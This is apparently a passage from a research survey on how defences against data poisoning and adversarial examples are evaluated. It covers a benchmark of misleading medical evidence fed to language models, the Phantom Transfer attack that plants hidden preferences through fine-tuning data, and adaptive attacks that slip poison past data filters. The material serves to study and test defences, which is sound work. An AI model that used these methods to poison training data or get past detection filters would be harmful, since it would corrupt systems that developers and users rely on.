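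In a leaderboard snapshot from late 2024, the best repair method for language models had an average fidelity of 0.52. The averages in the snapshot imply that 12 of the 21 test models were poisoned and 9 were clean. With that split, a method that changed nothing would average 0.43, only 0.09 lower, because it would score 0 on the poisoned models and 1 on the clean ones.

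## Text written by language models, with known poison in it

Language models were the systems under test in TrojAI's later rounds. They can also write the test data, which lets researchers build benchmarks about subjects such as medicine, where nobody can write a formula for realistic inputs. The researcher gives the model a source item, such as an exam question, and asks for either an ordinary text or a misleading one. The procedure is still random, and the researcher still knows which request produced which text.

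However, the distribution no longer has a usable formula. The probability of a text depends on billions of weights, the prompt and any later filtering, and many companies keep their models' weights secret. So, as with real data, nobody can compute the best possible detector or the strongest possible attack.

The labels are also less certain than in Gaussian data, where a point from the positive cluster is positive by definition. A model asked for a passage supporting a wrong diagnosis may accidentally write one that supports the right diagnosis, so text labeled "poisoned" may not have the effect the researcher asked for.

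### Misleading medical evidence

*Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026) presents a benchmark for language models that answer medical exam questions using outside text, which is either a passage of evidence or a chain of reasoning that leads to an answer. The attacker changes only what the model reads while answering, not its training data, so the attack is closer to evasion than to data poisoning as defined in the first section.

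They made the benchmark in five steps.

1. Take a question from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, or from MedReason, a harder source. Keep the original question as a clean control.
2. Have a language model, Kimi-k2.5, write a text that leads to a wrong answer. There are four kinds of misleading passage, such as an outdated guideline, and three kinds of faulty reasoning, such as settling on a diagnosis too early.
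3. Discard texts that fail automatic checks of their format and medical terms, or in which a language model finds no plausible error.
4. Show the rest to three language-model judges, and keep a text only if at least two of them vote that it is subtly wrong.
5. Give the accepted texts to an undefended system and compare its accuracy with its accuracy on the clean controls.

The evaluated set has 4,445 poisoned items. MedQA questions account for 2,400 passages and 1,503 reasoning chains, and MedReason questions for 241 passages and 301 reasoning chains.

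The misleading passages cut the undefended system's accuracy from 85.7% to 33.3%, and the faulty reasoning cut it from 86.2% to 59.1%. Without the clean controls, nobody could tell how many wrong answers came from the poison and how many from hard questions.

### What a medical expert made of the poison

One medically trained reviewer who had no part in building the benchmark checked 196 accepted texts, 28 of each kind, without seeing the judges' votes. The reviewer scored each text from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it was medically plausible, whether the error was hard to spot, and whether it supported a wrong answer.

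Of the 196 texts, 93.9% scored at least 1 on all three questions, which shows that most of the poison is credible and points the wrong way. Only 33.2% scored 2 on all three, a figure more relevant to whether the errors are well hidden. Among the passages, 58% did, but no reasoning chain or outdated guideline did, because the reviewer never gave either type the top score for subtlety.

The reviewer also found that 13 of the 196 texts supported the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues calculated their main results on all accepted texts, without removing such texts. A system that relies on one of them gets the question right, and the benchmark counts this as resisting poison. Because there was only one reviewer, it is also unknown how much experts would agree.

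### How the medical defences ranked

Zhang and colleagues compared defences on the four poisoned sets and three clean ones, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro to answer the questions. One of the clean sets, PubMedQA, includes real research abstracts that help answer its questions.

The paper's own defence, Med-TrustRouter, produces five candidate answers in different ways, for example with and without the outside text. A small trained controller then picks one, usually keeping the answer given without outside text unless another looks clearly better. InstructRAG, Astute RAG and FaithfulRAG are earlier methods for handling unreliable passages, and Gated Verify is a fixed rule used as a baseline. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The poisoned columns cover the MedQA questions, and the last two columns cover all seven sets.

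| Method | Poisoned passages | Poisoned reasoning | PubMedQA (clean) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore outside text | 86.4 | 88.7 | 48.1 | 75.0 | 48.1 |
| Use the retrieved text | 54.7 | 52.2 | 69.7 | 56.4 | 21.6 |
| FaithfulRAG | 86.6 | 90.6 | 63.1 | 75.6 | 56.7 |
| Gated Verify | 86.1 | 85.6 | 70.1 | 76.1 | 61.9 |
| Astute RAG | 91.0 | 91.9 | 54.8 | 76.3 | 54.8 |
| InstructRAG | 91.0 | 88.1 | 72.2 | 78.0 | 54.6 |
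| Med-TrustRouter | 88.1 | 89.2 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 69.2 |

A model that ignores all outside text does well on the poisoned sets because it never reads the poison, but it does badly on PubMedQA, where it needs the abstracts. Astute RAG has a similar weakness. A benchmark with only poisoned items would have ranked it first without revealing this weakness.

Med-TrustRouter has the highest average, but its lead over InstructRAG is small enough to be noise. Its lead on the worst set is larger, and resampling tests support that lead over the three earlier methods. Its 7-point lead over Gated Verify is less certain. Both methods score lowest on the MedReason sets, which have only 85 and 97 test items, so each score has a standard error of about 5 points and the gap is about one standard error of the difference. Med-TrustRouter also needs almost six model calls per question, compared with one for the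 simplest methods.

### Phantom Transfer: six conditions for defending training data

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested defences against poison in language models' fine-tuning data. Their datasets of ordinary requests and short answers look harmless, but a model trained on one of them comes to favour a chosen target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The attack success rate is the share of 50 questions, such as "Name your favorite country", that the model answers with the target.

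Two of the defences come in a basic and an oracle version. In the basic version, the defender looks for poison without knowing how the attack works or what it targets. In the oracle version, the defender knows both. No real defender would know that much, and if an oracle defence fails, the same method is unlikely to do better with less information.

- **Random removal** deletes 10% of the items at random and serves as the control.
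- **Word frequency** removes items with words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset. The basic version uses a public dataset as the reference. The oracle version uses clean answers written by the same model, so that only the poison differs.
- **Language-model judge** removes items that a judge finds suspicious. In the basic version, the judge first reads up to 1,000 items and describes any suspicious themes. In the oracle version, it receives a full description of the attack.
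- **Paraphrasing** has another model rewrite every answer and removes nothing.

With both versions of the two filters, this makes six conditions. Draganov and colleagues ran each on four targets and four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2. The table shows results for data written by Gemma-3. The removal figures are ranges over the four targets, and the success rates are averages over the 16 combinations of target and model.

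| Condition | Poisoned items removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 51% |
| Random removal | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | – | 36% |

After training on clean data, the average success rate was below 1%, so every defence left most of the attack's effect in place. Paraphrasing helped most, giving a lower success rate than random removal in 15 of the 16 combinations. The oracle judge gave a lower rate than random removal in 14, but by only 8 points on average.

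The control also shows how much results vary between training runs. For OLMo-2 and Stalin, the success rate was 2% with no defence and 35% after random removal, although deleting a tenth of the poison should not strengthen the attack. A single pair of runs could therefore make a useless defence look effective, or an effective one look useless.

The detection rates are no better than chance. Draganov and colleagues set the basic word-frequency filter to flag about 5% of a clean dataset, and it flagged about the same share of the poison. The basic judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, a larger share than in any of the poisoned ones.

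A filter could also score this badly because it is broken, so they tested the same kinds of filter on attacks from earlier work. Both basic filters caught every poisoned item in a dataset with an obvious trigger word. The oracle judge caught every poisoned item in two datasets designed to change a model's behaviour more indirectly, while the oracle word-frequency filter caught all of one and none of the other. So at least the judge can find some well-hidden poison when it is told what to look for.

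They also tested five further defences on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four of them look for unusual items in a numerical representation of the text, and they left attack success rates between 30% and 82%. The fifth was a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison. It sorted text into five classes, clean text and the four targets, and was right 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the Stalin data best, and stopped the attack only for that target.

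The design favours the attacker because every item in the main datasets is poisoned, so a filter that removes 6% leaves a dataset that is still entirely poisoned. Random removal deletes more poison than any of the four filters in the table. In a separate test, the attack weakened as the share of clean data grew, so these success rates probably overstate the danger from a dataset with only a little poison. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers could find the poison.

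### Judges with the generator's blind spots

The medical benchmark used language models both to write the poison and to choose which of it to keep. If the judges share the generator's factual errors, they can accept a correct text as wrong, which may be how the 13 failures got through. A judge may also miss a convincing error and vote that the text is correct, unless it is given the right answer. The filter would then discard the most convincing poison.

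Using three judges protects against this only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. By the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation, ten such judges carry as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and three would carry as much as about 2.1. The correlation was higher among the most capable judges they tested, including those from different companies.

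*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a lower estimate. It tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were worth about two independent votes. Models from the same developer also share more errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Zhang and colleagues do not name their three judges, so it is unclear whether they were different models or whether Kimi-k2.5 was one of them.

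A judge from the same family as the generator might also be biased towards the generator's text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. But Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that this preference disappears when judges don't know who produced the work and there is no writing style to recognise. So hiding the author's name may not be enough if the judge can recognise the style.

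### Poison recognisable by its style

Writing style can also reveal which passages are poisoned. Med-TrustRouter relies partly on a separate language model that rates whether a passage is trustworthy. This model identified about 93% of the poisoned passages, which seems high for errors that had passed a test of subtlety. But it was distinguishing misleading passages written by Kimi-k2.5 from real abstracts in PubMedQA, so a detector that only recognised text written by a language model could have done equally well without checking the medical claims. The rating model was also instructed not to reject a real biomedical abstract just because its result is narrow.

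Zhang and colleagues hid the name of the source dataset from their controller because providing it raised the lowest score by about 2 points. The trust rating may reveal much the same information, because PubMedQA is the only dataset with genuine evidence from the literature. This could be tested by giving the rating model correct passages written by Kimi-k2.5. If it rejected those too, it would be detecting the writer rather than the error.

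Draganov and colleagues avoid this problem in their oracle word-frequency filter by comparing poisoned and clean answers from the same model. The filter still failed, but *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) found a trace of the poison by looking at the dataset as a whole. Jürß and Liò turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the numbers for clean answers to the same requests, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then found the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that were closest to this average.

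With clean answers from the same model as a reference, at least one of the 20 terms was related to the hidden target in 97% of cases, compared with 7% for targets that the dataset did not have. So a pattern too faint to see in single answers can show up across thousands of them. The method often finds only the general subject, such as religion instead of Catholicism, and it does not identify which items are poisoned. Jürß and Liò tested it only on datasets that were entirely poisoned.

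### Results that depend on the model that wrote the data

The trace is much harder to find when the defender doesn't know which model wrote the data. In that case, Jürß and Liò had to use clean answers from other models as the reference, and the share of targets found dropped from 97% to 57%, while false alarms rose from 7% to 11%. The same preference also appears differently in each model's text, so a detector tuned to one model's poison could miss another's. For the pro-UK data, the closest words included "telly" and "bloke" when GPT-4.1 wrote it, and "Antiques" and "Vintage" when Gemma-3 did.

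The strength of the attack also depends on which model writes the data. Draganov and colleagues found that, without a defence, the average success rate was 51% for data written by Gemma-3 and 37% for GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1's pro-Stalin data had almost no effect on any of the four models. The defences in the table were tested only on Gemma-3's data, so they might rank differently on another model's data.

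Kimi-k2.5 wrote all the poison in the medical benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues also tested it as the model answering the questions. *Silencer* (2025) found that language models generally score higher on benchmarks they wrote themselves, and *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) warns that the bias may compound when the same model also grades the answers. With poison, the bias could raise or lower a model's score, since the model might find its own misleading arguments unusually easy to see through or unusually convincing.

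Med-TrustRouter averaged 81.6% with Kimi-k2.5 answering and 78.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though its lowest score was about a point lower with Kimi-k2.5. The comparison is inconclusive because the two models differ in medical knowledge and Zhang and colleagues also changed the model that rates the evidence. In a clearer test, several models would write poison for the same questions, and each model would then answer with every version.

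## How defences are compared on simulated data

When researchers know the model that generated the data, they can measure how far each defence is from the best possible one and, at least in simple cases, design the strongest attack on that defence. But nobody can calculate the best possible defence for text written by language models.

### The steps of a comparison

A full comparison has six steps.

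1. Choose the data-generating model and the attacker's limits. The limit is ε for changes to test inputs, and ρ and the constraint set for poisoning.
2. Calculate the lowest achievable error. This is the Bayes error for poisoning and the lowest possible robust error for changes to test inputs.
3. Train on clean data without a defence and then with each defence, to measure what each one costs when nobody attacks.
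4. Attack each defence adaptively, within the same limits.
5. Repeat with new random seeds and at several levels of difficulty, for example with more overlap between the classes.
6. For each defence, report the gap between its error under attack and the lowest achievable error, together with its cost on clean data.

Under poisoning, perhaps no defence can reach the Bayes error, so the gap between a defence's error and the Bayes error is only an upper limit on how much a better defence could reduce the error.

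### Two filters and an attacker who knows about them

The poisoning example from the first section shows why the fourth step matters. It has 500 clean training points per class, means of −2 and +2, and a threshold midway between the class averages. The attacker may add 30 points anywhere between −10 and 10.

Without a defence, the attacker puts all 30 points at 10 with negative labels, which raises the error from 2.28% to about 2.90%.

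A defender could remove every training point below −4 or above 4. This filter discards about 2.3% of the clean data but leaves the threshold at 0, because both classes lose the same share of their outer tails. If the attacker still puts the poison at 10, the filter removes all of it and the error returns to 2.28%. Anyone who ran only this test would conclude that the filter is completely effective.

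An attacker who knows about the filter puts the points at 4, where the filter does not remove them. The threshold then moves to 0.17 and the error rises to about 2.4%, so the filter prevents about three quarters of the damage.

A stricter filter removes any point more than 2 away from the mean of its labelled class. A point at 4 with a negative label is 6 away from the negative mean, so this filter removes it. The table compares the two filters. Added error is the gap to the Bayes error, in percentage points.

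| Defence | Clean points removed | Added error, poison at 10 | Added error, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Remove points beyond ±4 | 2.3% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Remove points more than 2 from their class mean | 4.6% | 0 | 0.02 |

With the poison at 10, the two filters look equally effective, and the first looks preferable because it discards less clean data. Under the adaptive attack, the second is much more effective. However, it uses the true class means, which a real defender would have to estimate from data that may contain poison.

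### Seeds and difficulty

These figures leave out random variation between samples. In a single random dataset, the added error under the adaptive attack on the first filter would typically differ from 0.16 points by about 0.06 points. Averaging over 100 seeds reduces this variation to about 0.006 points.

Difficulty also affects the comparison. If the standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the first filter removes 16% of the clean data, seven times as much as it removes at 1. The adaptive attack then adds 0.10 points of error, compared with 0.35 without a filter, so the filter still prevents about 70% of the damage.

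In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) used a single fixed seed, which makes some of their results hard to interpret. They gave random wrong labels to some of the training images and measured how much accuracy fell. For a linear support vector machine on Fashion-MNIST, changing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, but changing 20% lowered it by only 6.0. With 2,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so the difference may be due to chance.

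Khan and Abusaqer evaluated label changes and backdoors on subsets of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and used no simulated data. Backdoor success rates were 97% to 100%, but the researchers tested no defences and left them to future work.

### Stronger attacks on data filters

Published filters have failed for the same reason as the cut at ±4. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied five filters. Each removes the most unusual 5% of the training points in each class, but they measure "unusual" differently.

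- The L2 filter uses a point's distance from its class average.
- The slab filter uses the same distance, but only along the line between the two class averages.
- The loss filter uses how badly a classifier trained on all the data fits the point.
- The SVD filter uses how far the point lies outside the few directions in which most of the data vary.
- The k-NN filter uses the distance to the point's fifth-nearest neighbour.

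(The Enron filter that Suya and colleagues tested combines the first two measures.)

Koh and colleagues found that none of the older attacks they tried could evade these filters. They then designed three attacks to evade them, and these did serious damage whichever of the five filters the defender used. With 3% poisoned data, the error of a linear support vector machine rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

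The attacks rely on two ideas. The first is to put many poisoned points close together, so that each has near neighbours and looks normal. In the one-dimensional example, all 30 points at 10 would pass the k-NN filter because each has 29 others at distance zero. The filter would remove isolated clean points instead, and the error would be about 3.0%, slightly higher than with no filter.

Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poison in this way need not weaken an attack. The proof covers two-class support vector machines and logistic regression. It assumes that the set of points the filter accepts for each class is fixed and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Under these conditions, an attacker who can produce a classifier with many different poisoned points can produce the same classifier with no more points at just two locations, one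 for each class. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker could get around this by adding a little noise to each copy.

The second idea is to search for the most damaging points that a filter will accept, as the attacker in the example does by choosing 4. This works well against the L2 and slab filters because they depend on the class averages. A small amount of poison barely moves those averages, so the attacker can predict roughly which points the filter will remove.

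For emails and film reviews, the poisoned points must also contain each word a whole number of times. Koh and colleagues first search for the best fractional counts and then round each one up or down at random. Rounding can push a point past the L2 filter's limit. A count of 0.1 becomes 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so its square rises from 0.01 to an average of 0.1. With 1,000 such words, the point's squared length grows from 10 to about 100. The attack therefore limits the expected squared distance after rounding instead of the distance before it.

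Removing points with a high loss does not reliably defend against poisoning, because the attacker can choose poison that the poisoned classifier fits well. A stronger penalty on large weights limits the influence of any single point, but it can make the classifier easier to poison.

Koh and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of information, including the clean training data and the test set. A real attacker would usually know less and might do less damage. The results still show that a filter's success against older attacks is poor evidence that it is secure. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) states that filters that assume poison lies far from clean data are easy to break.

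The same problem appears in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that accounts for the risk of detection, and it bypassed leading defences. They also proposed a way to compare attacks that balance damage and stealth differently. Their defence, BayesClean, improves on earlier ones when the attack is stealthy and many points are poisoned.

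Defenders can also exploit clustering. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) presents four defences against Beta Poisoning, an attack whose poisoned points lie close to one another and near the average of the target class. These defences use that closeness to detect the points, although it helps them evade the k-NN filter. An adaptive test of the defences would let the attacker spread the points out, then measure how much damage the attack still does.

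### Learners that tolerate altered data

A defender can also change the learner instead of the data, which avoids discarding any clean data. In the one-dimensional example, the learner could put its threshold midway between the class medians instead of the class averages. A median depends on how many points lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are, so no choice of 30 poisoned points adds more than about 0.01 percentage points of error.

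Park, Weimer and Lee (2017), in *Resilient Linear Classification*, studied this kind of defence for linear classifiers, which have a straight boundary. Their attacker can replace a limited number of training points in each class with any values. They assume that some linear classifier separates the original data perfectly, so all errors are due to the attack. Under the worst possible attack, they measure the share of each class's original training points that the classifier gets wrong, and take the higher share. A value of 1 means that the attacker can make the classifier mislabel a whole class.

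They compared three learners.

- **A support vector machine** can reach a value of 1 after the attacker replaces a single point, because its loss keeps growing with distance.
- **A 0–1 learner** chooses the boundary with the fewest training errors, so a single distant point counts as only one error. It can still fail completely if the attacker replaces half of either class, or if the total number of replaced points reaches the size of the smaller class.
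- **A majority learner** also minimises the number of errors, but it may only choose a boundary that gets more than half of each class right. It can fail completely only if the attacker replaces at least half of one class, and Park and colleagues prove that none of the linear learners they consider can tolerate more.

The result for the support vector machine assumes that the attacker can move the point as far as necessary. One poisoned point added to the 1,000 clean ones in the example would have to be about 2,900 from the centre to reverse the classifier, according to Suya and colleagues' formula for a classifier with a fixed weight. Checking that points fall within the permitted range would stop that attack, but Park and colleagues point out that the defender may not know the range and that an attacker might tamper with the data after the check.

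For the majority learner, they also derive the worst possible result. If each class has n points and the attacker replaces a of them in each, with a less than half of n, the share of a class that the learner gets wrong is at most

min(3a, a + (n − 1)/2) / n.

The first term comes from counting errors. The boundary that was perfect on the original data makes at most 2a errors on the altered data, so the learner's boundary makes no more. All 2a errors could fall in one class, and the learner's boundary could also misclassify the a original points that the attacker replaced in that class. The second term comes from the majority rule, which allows at most (n − 1)/2 errors in each class of the altered data. With 50 points per class and 10 replaced in each, the limit is 60%.

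Park and colleagues tested the learners on data from two Gaussian classes, with 20 positive and 80 negative points. Moving one point far away made the support vector machine misclassify every positive point but did not affect the other two learners. They then moved 24 negative points on top of the positive ones. The 0–1 learner misclassified all 20 positive points, because that produced fewer errors than misclassifying the 24 negative ones. The majority rule does not allow this, and the majority learner still classified some of the positive points correctly.

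They also compared the formula with simulated attacks. For each number of replaced points, they generated 100 datasets and attacked each one in 100 random ways. The worst result never exceeded the limit. Random attacks could easily miss the worst case, so the proof is stronger evidence than the simulation.

The ranking was the same on a small set of heart recordings, with 37 points in one class and 49 in the other. After the attacker replaced about 43% of each class, the first two learners misclassified every point in one class. The majority learner misclassified 59% of its worst class, which would still make it useless in a pacemaker. It is also slow to train, so Park and colleagues used only a fifth of the available training data.

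### Randomised and deterministic classifiers

A classifier can also try to resist attacks by choosing at random between several rules for each input. The attacker knows the rules and their probabilities but not which rule the classifier will use. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which all inputs labelled negative are at 0, half of those labelled positive are at −1, and the other half are at 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1.

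One rule predicts "positive" below −0.5 and the other predicts "positive" above 0.5. Each has a clean error of 25% and a robust error of 100%. If the classifier picks one of them at random with equal probability, the attacker has to choose whether to move a negative input to −1 or to 1, and either move causes an error in only one of the rules. The attack on negative inputs then succeeds half the time, and the robust error falls to 75%.

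This example also shows why a randomised classifier needs its own kind of attack. As the input increases, one rule's score rises at the same rate as the other's falls, so their average is constant. An attack that follows the gradient of the average score would never move an input, and the robust error would seem to be 25% instead of 75%.

Meunier and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which both sides may randomise. They prove that the lowest robust error a randomised classifier can approach equals the highest error the attacker can force without seeing the classifier. At that point, called a mixed Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

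Meunier and colleagues compared random mixtures of classifiers with single classifiers on a simulated dataset with two features. The negative class is a Gaussian cluster around the origin, and the positive class is split evenly between Gaussian clusters around (−3, 0) and (3, 0). All three clusters have a standard deviation of 1. They drew 1,000 training points and generated ten random linear classifiers with a clean error below 40%. To attack a point, they tried 1,000 random positions within ε of it and kept the one most likely to cause an error. Once ε exceeded 2, the best random mixture of the ten classifiers had a lower robust error than the best single one.

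Calculating the lowest achievable error, the second step of the procedure, makes this result look less impressive. Shifting every negative point by 3 to the left or right, with equal probability, reproduces the positive class exactly. The attacker can therefore pair every negative input with a positive one 3 away and, once ε reaches 1.5, move both to the same place. By the pairing argument of Bhagoji and colleagues, no classifier, random or not, can then have a robust error below 50%. A classifier that always answers "negative" achieves 50%, so in the range where randomisation helped, ignoring the input would have worked at least as well. In the small example too, always answering "negative" has a robust error of 50%, compared with 75% for the coin toss.

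The experiment shows that mixing can improve on a fixed collection of classifiers, which is useful to someone who already has several trained networks. But these ten classifiers were a weak collection. The best linear classifier for this dataset has a clean error of about 30%, while a rule with one cut on each side of the negative cluster has about 9%.

On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of neural networks on adversarial examples designed against the current mixture. At ε = 8/255, the mixtures classified over 1 percentage point more of the attacked images correctly than a single adversarially trained network, with no extra loss of accuracy on clean images. Training two networks this way took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training. Meunier and colleagues trained each mixture only twice and kept the better result, and they acknowledge that precise conclusions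 are hard to draw.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that the usual gradient attacks were poorly suited to an earlier randomised defence, and that an adaptive attack designed for it removed the apparent gains. According to the same paper, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences in 2020, although the original researchers had tested most of them with adaptive attacks. An attack adapted to one defence may therefore be too weak against another.

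*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that a second group independently broke the randomised defence. The paper also derives the conditions under which a random mixture is more robust than its members, and a method for finding the best probabilities.

### Generated data inside the defence

Simulated data can also be part of a defence. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the defender has a small set of trusted clean examples and wants to check a much larger training set. The method has three steps.

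1. Train a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the trusted examples. A GAN consists of a generator, which makes artificial examples, and a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. An additional classifier checks that each artificial example fits its label. The defender generates examples until they and the trusted ones together are as numerous as the original training set.
2. Train a second GAN on this enlarged set and keep its discriminator, which gives higher scores to examples that resemble clean data.
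3. Score the rest of the original training set and remove every point whose score is more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average for the enlarged set.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, this cut removes about 2.5% of clean data. De-Pois has to estimate the clean data's distribution from the trusted examples, so its quality depends on them.

Chen and colleagues tested the method against four attacks. The table shows the share of points that each defence correctly identified as clean or poisoned, with ρ at 20% and a trusted set one fifth the size of the training set. The Fourclass dataset has two features and 862 points.

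| Attack | Data | De-Pois | Best older defence reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, with correct labels | CIFAR-10 | 86.9% | 90.9% |
| Poison made by a GAN | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 63.6% |
| Changed labels | Fourclass | 92.9% | 84.0% |
| Attack on regression | House prices | 83.8% | 88.6% |

De-Pois did best against two of the four attacks. The paper's abstract reports an average accuracy above 90%, but at this poisoning ratio the average over the four attacks is 85.5%, rising to about 88% with the largest trusted set.

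The main claim for De-Pois is that a single defence can work against many kinds of attack. The results partly support this, since its accuracy was well above chance in all four cases. They don't show how much more general it is than older defences, because Chen and colleagues report results for each older defence only against the attacks they consider it suited to.

The method also needs enough trusted data. When the trusted set shrank from 5% to 0.5% of the training data, average accuracy fell from about 90% to 70%. Accuracy fell by about 10% when some of the trusted set was poisoned, and dropped quickly once the poisoned share exceeded 20%.

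A defence can also have high detection accuracy and still fail. In the one-dimensional example, the filter at ±4 keeps about 977 of the 1,000 clean points and all 30 poisoned points at 4, so it classifies 95% of the points correctly without removing any poison. The trained model's final error would show this failure, but Chen and colleagues' main comparisons use detection scores.

None of their attacks was designed to evade De-Pois. One attack has a setting that makes the poison harder to detect. They used a middle value because higher values make detection harder for both De-Pois and the older defence. An adaptive attacker could train a copy of the scoring network on similar data and choose the most damaging points that score above the cutoff, as the attacker in the example does by putting the poison at 4.

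## Whether results on simulated data hold on real data

An explanation, a ranking of defences or an error rate found on simulated data can carry over to real data. The comparison of two filters in the previous section produced all three. It showed why a fixed cutoff fails, that the filter around each class mean works better than the cut at ±4, and that an adaptive attack adds 0.16 percentage points of error under the weaker filter.

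The best test of an explanation is to change the supposed cause in real data, hold everything else fixed and look for the predicted effect. Suya and colleagues did this by widening the pixel limits on handwritten digits, and Carmon and colleagues did it by adding unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10. A pattern in real data that matches the explanation, such as the correlations in Suya and colleagues' table of real datasets or the pattern in Rose and colleagues' census data, is weaker evidence because it may have other causes.

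To test whether a ranking of defences on simulated data holds on real data, researchers have to run the same defences on both and attack each one adaptively on both. The number of defences matters because two would come out in the same order by chance half the time, while five would do so only once in 120 times.

Error rates are the hardest results to generalize from simulated to real data, because the simulated data must match the real data in everything that affects the error. The only sure way to check an error rate is to measure it on real data, which makes the simulated figure unnecessary.

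### When real and generated data barely overlap

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, study classifiers that are trained on generated data and then applied to real data. They assume that generated and real images differ only in their distribution and follow the same labelling rule, so an image of a bear is labelled "bear" whether it came from a camera or a generator.

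Training on generated data works if the generator covers everything that occurs in real data. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in real data as in generated data, a classifier's error on real data is at most ten times its error on generated data. An error of 0.1% on generated data then means at most 1% on real data. The same argument applies to robust error, since whether an attack succeeds on a given input doesn't depend on where the input came from. Odunlami and colleagues prove that under this kind of condition, a classifier trained on generated data improves with more data at the same rate as one trained on real data, up to a constant factor.

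The guarantee fails if some real inputs fall in a region where the generator produces no data. Training can't penalise mistakes in that region, even with unlimited generated data. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible type of model can be almost optimal on the generated data and almost as wrong as possible on the real inputs the generator misses.

A classifier can do well on generated data and fail on real data even when the two distributions are very similar. Suppose every real input is an even number of thousandths and every generated input is an odd number of thousandths. Moving each input by 0.001 would turn one dataset into the other, but they have no value in common. A classifier that checks the last digit can follow the best rule on generated inputs and do the opposite on real ones. Many earlier guarantees rely on the Wasserstein distance, the average distance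 needed to move one distribution onto another, and a small value doesn't rule out this failure.

Limiting how fast a classifier's score can change prevents its predicted class from changing between a generated input and real inputs close enough to it. If the score is 3 at a generated input and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the predicted class can't change within a distance of 1.5. If the true odds of the two classes also change slowly, a correct answer at a generated input ensures correct answers for all real inputs close enough to it. The extra error on real data is then at most the share of real inputs that are not close enough to any correctly classified generated input.

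This guarantee is weak for classifiers that are easy to attack, because the protected distance cannot exceed the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For an ordinary image network, that distance is tiny.

Odunlami and colleagues also tested what usually happens in training. In two dimensions, they started with identical real and generated data and gradually moved the generated data away. When they moved it across the boundary between the classes, one class soon disappeared from the training set and the error on real data jumped to that of random guessing. At a shift of about 0.225, the best training runs still had the lowest possible error, while the worst were no better than guessing. When they moved the data along the boundary, the typical classifier still did much better than guessing, even when the real and generated data no longer overlapped. The effect of a mismatch therefore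 depends heavily on its direction, which nobody knows in advance for real images.

### Cats and bears from four image generators

For a more realistic test, Odunlami and colleagues took 1,300 photographs from each of eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears. A language model that can read images described each of the 10,400 photographs, and four image generators made new pictures from the descriptions, so the real and generated pictures show much the same things. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each made 10,400 pictures, and the slower HunyuanImage 3.0 made 1,000, for a total of 32,200.

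A network trained to tell real pictures from generated ones was right almost every time, which suggests that the two distributions overlap very little. This is not proof, because the test used a limited number of pictures. The network might also have relied on something trivial, such as traces of file compression in the photographs, which better preparation of the images could remove.

Odunlami and colleagues then trained a classifier on generated pictures with correct labels and real pictures with the opposite labels. Its error was 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on real ones. They stress that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier, since they had to use mislabelled real photographs to make it. But a poisoner could add such photographs on purpose, and testing only on generated pictures would not reveal the damage.

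Results for ordinary training were more encouraging. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network designs from 14 families only on generated pictures, then measured each network's error on generated and real test pictures. The two errors were positively correlated for every generator. The correlation was strongest for Qwen-Image, where the error on generated pictures explained 92% of the variation in the error on real ones.

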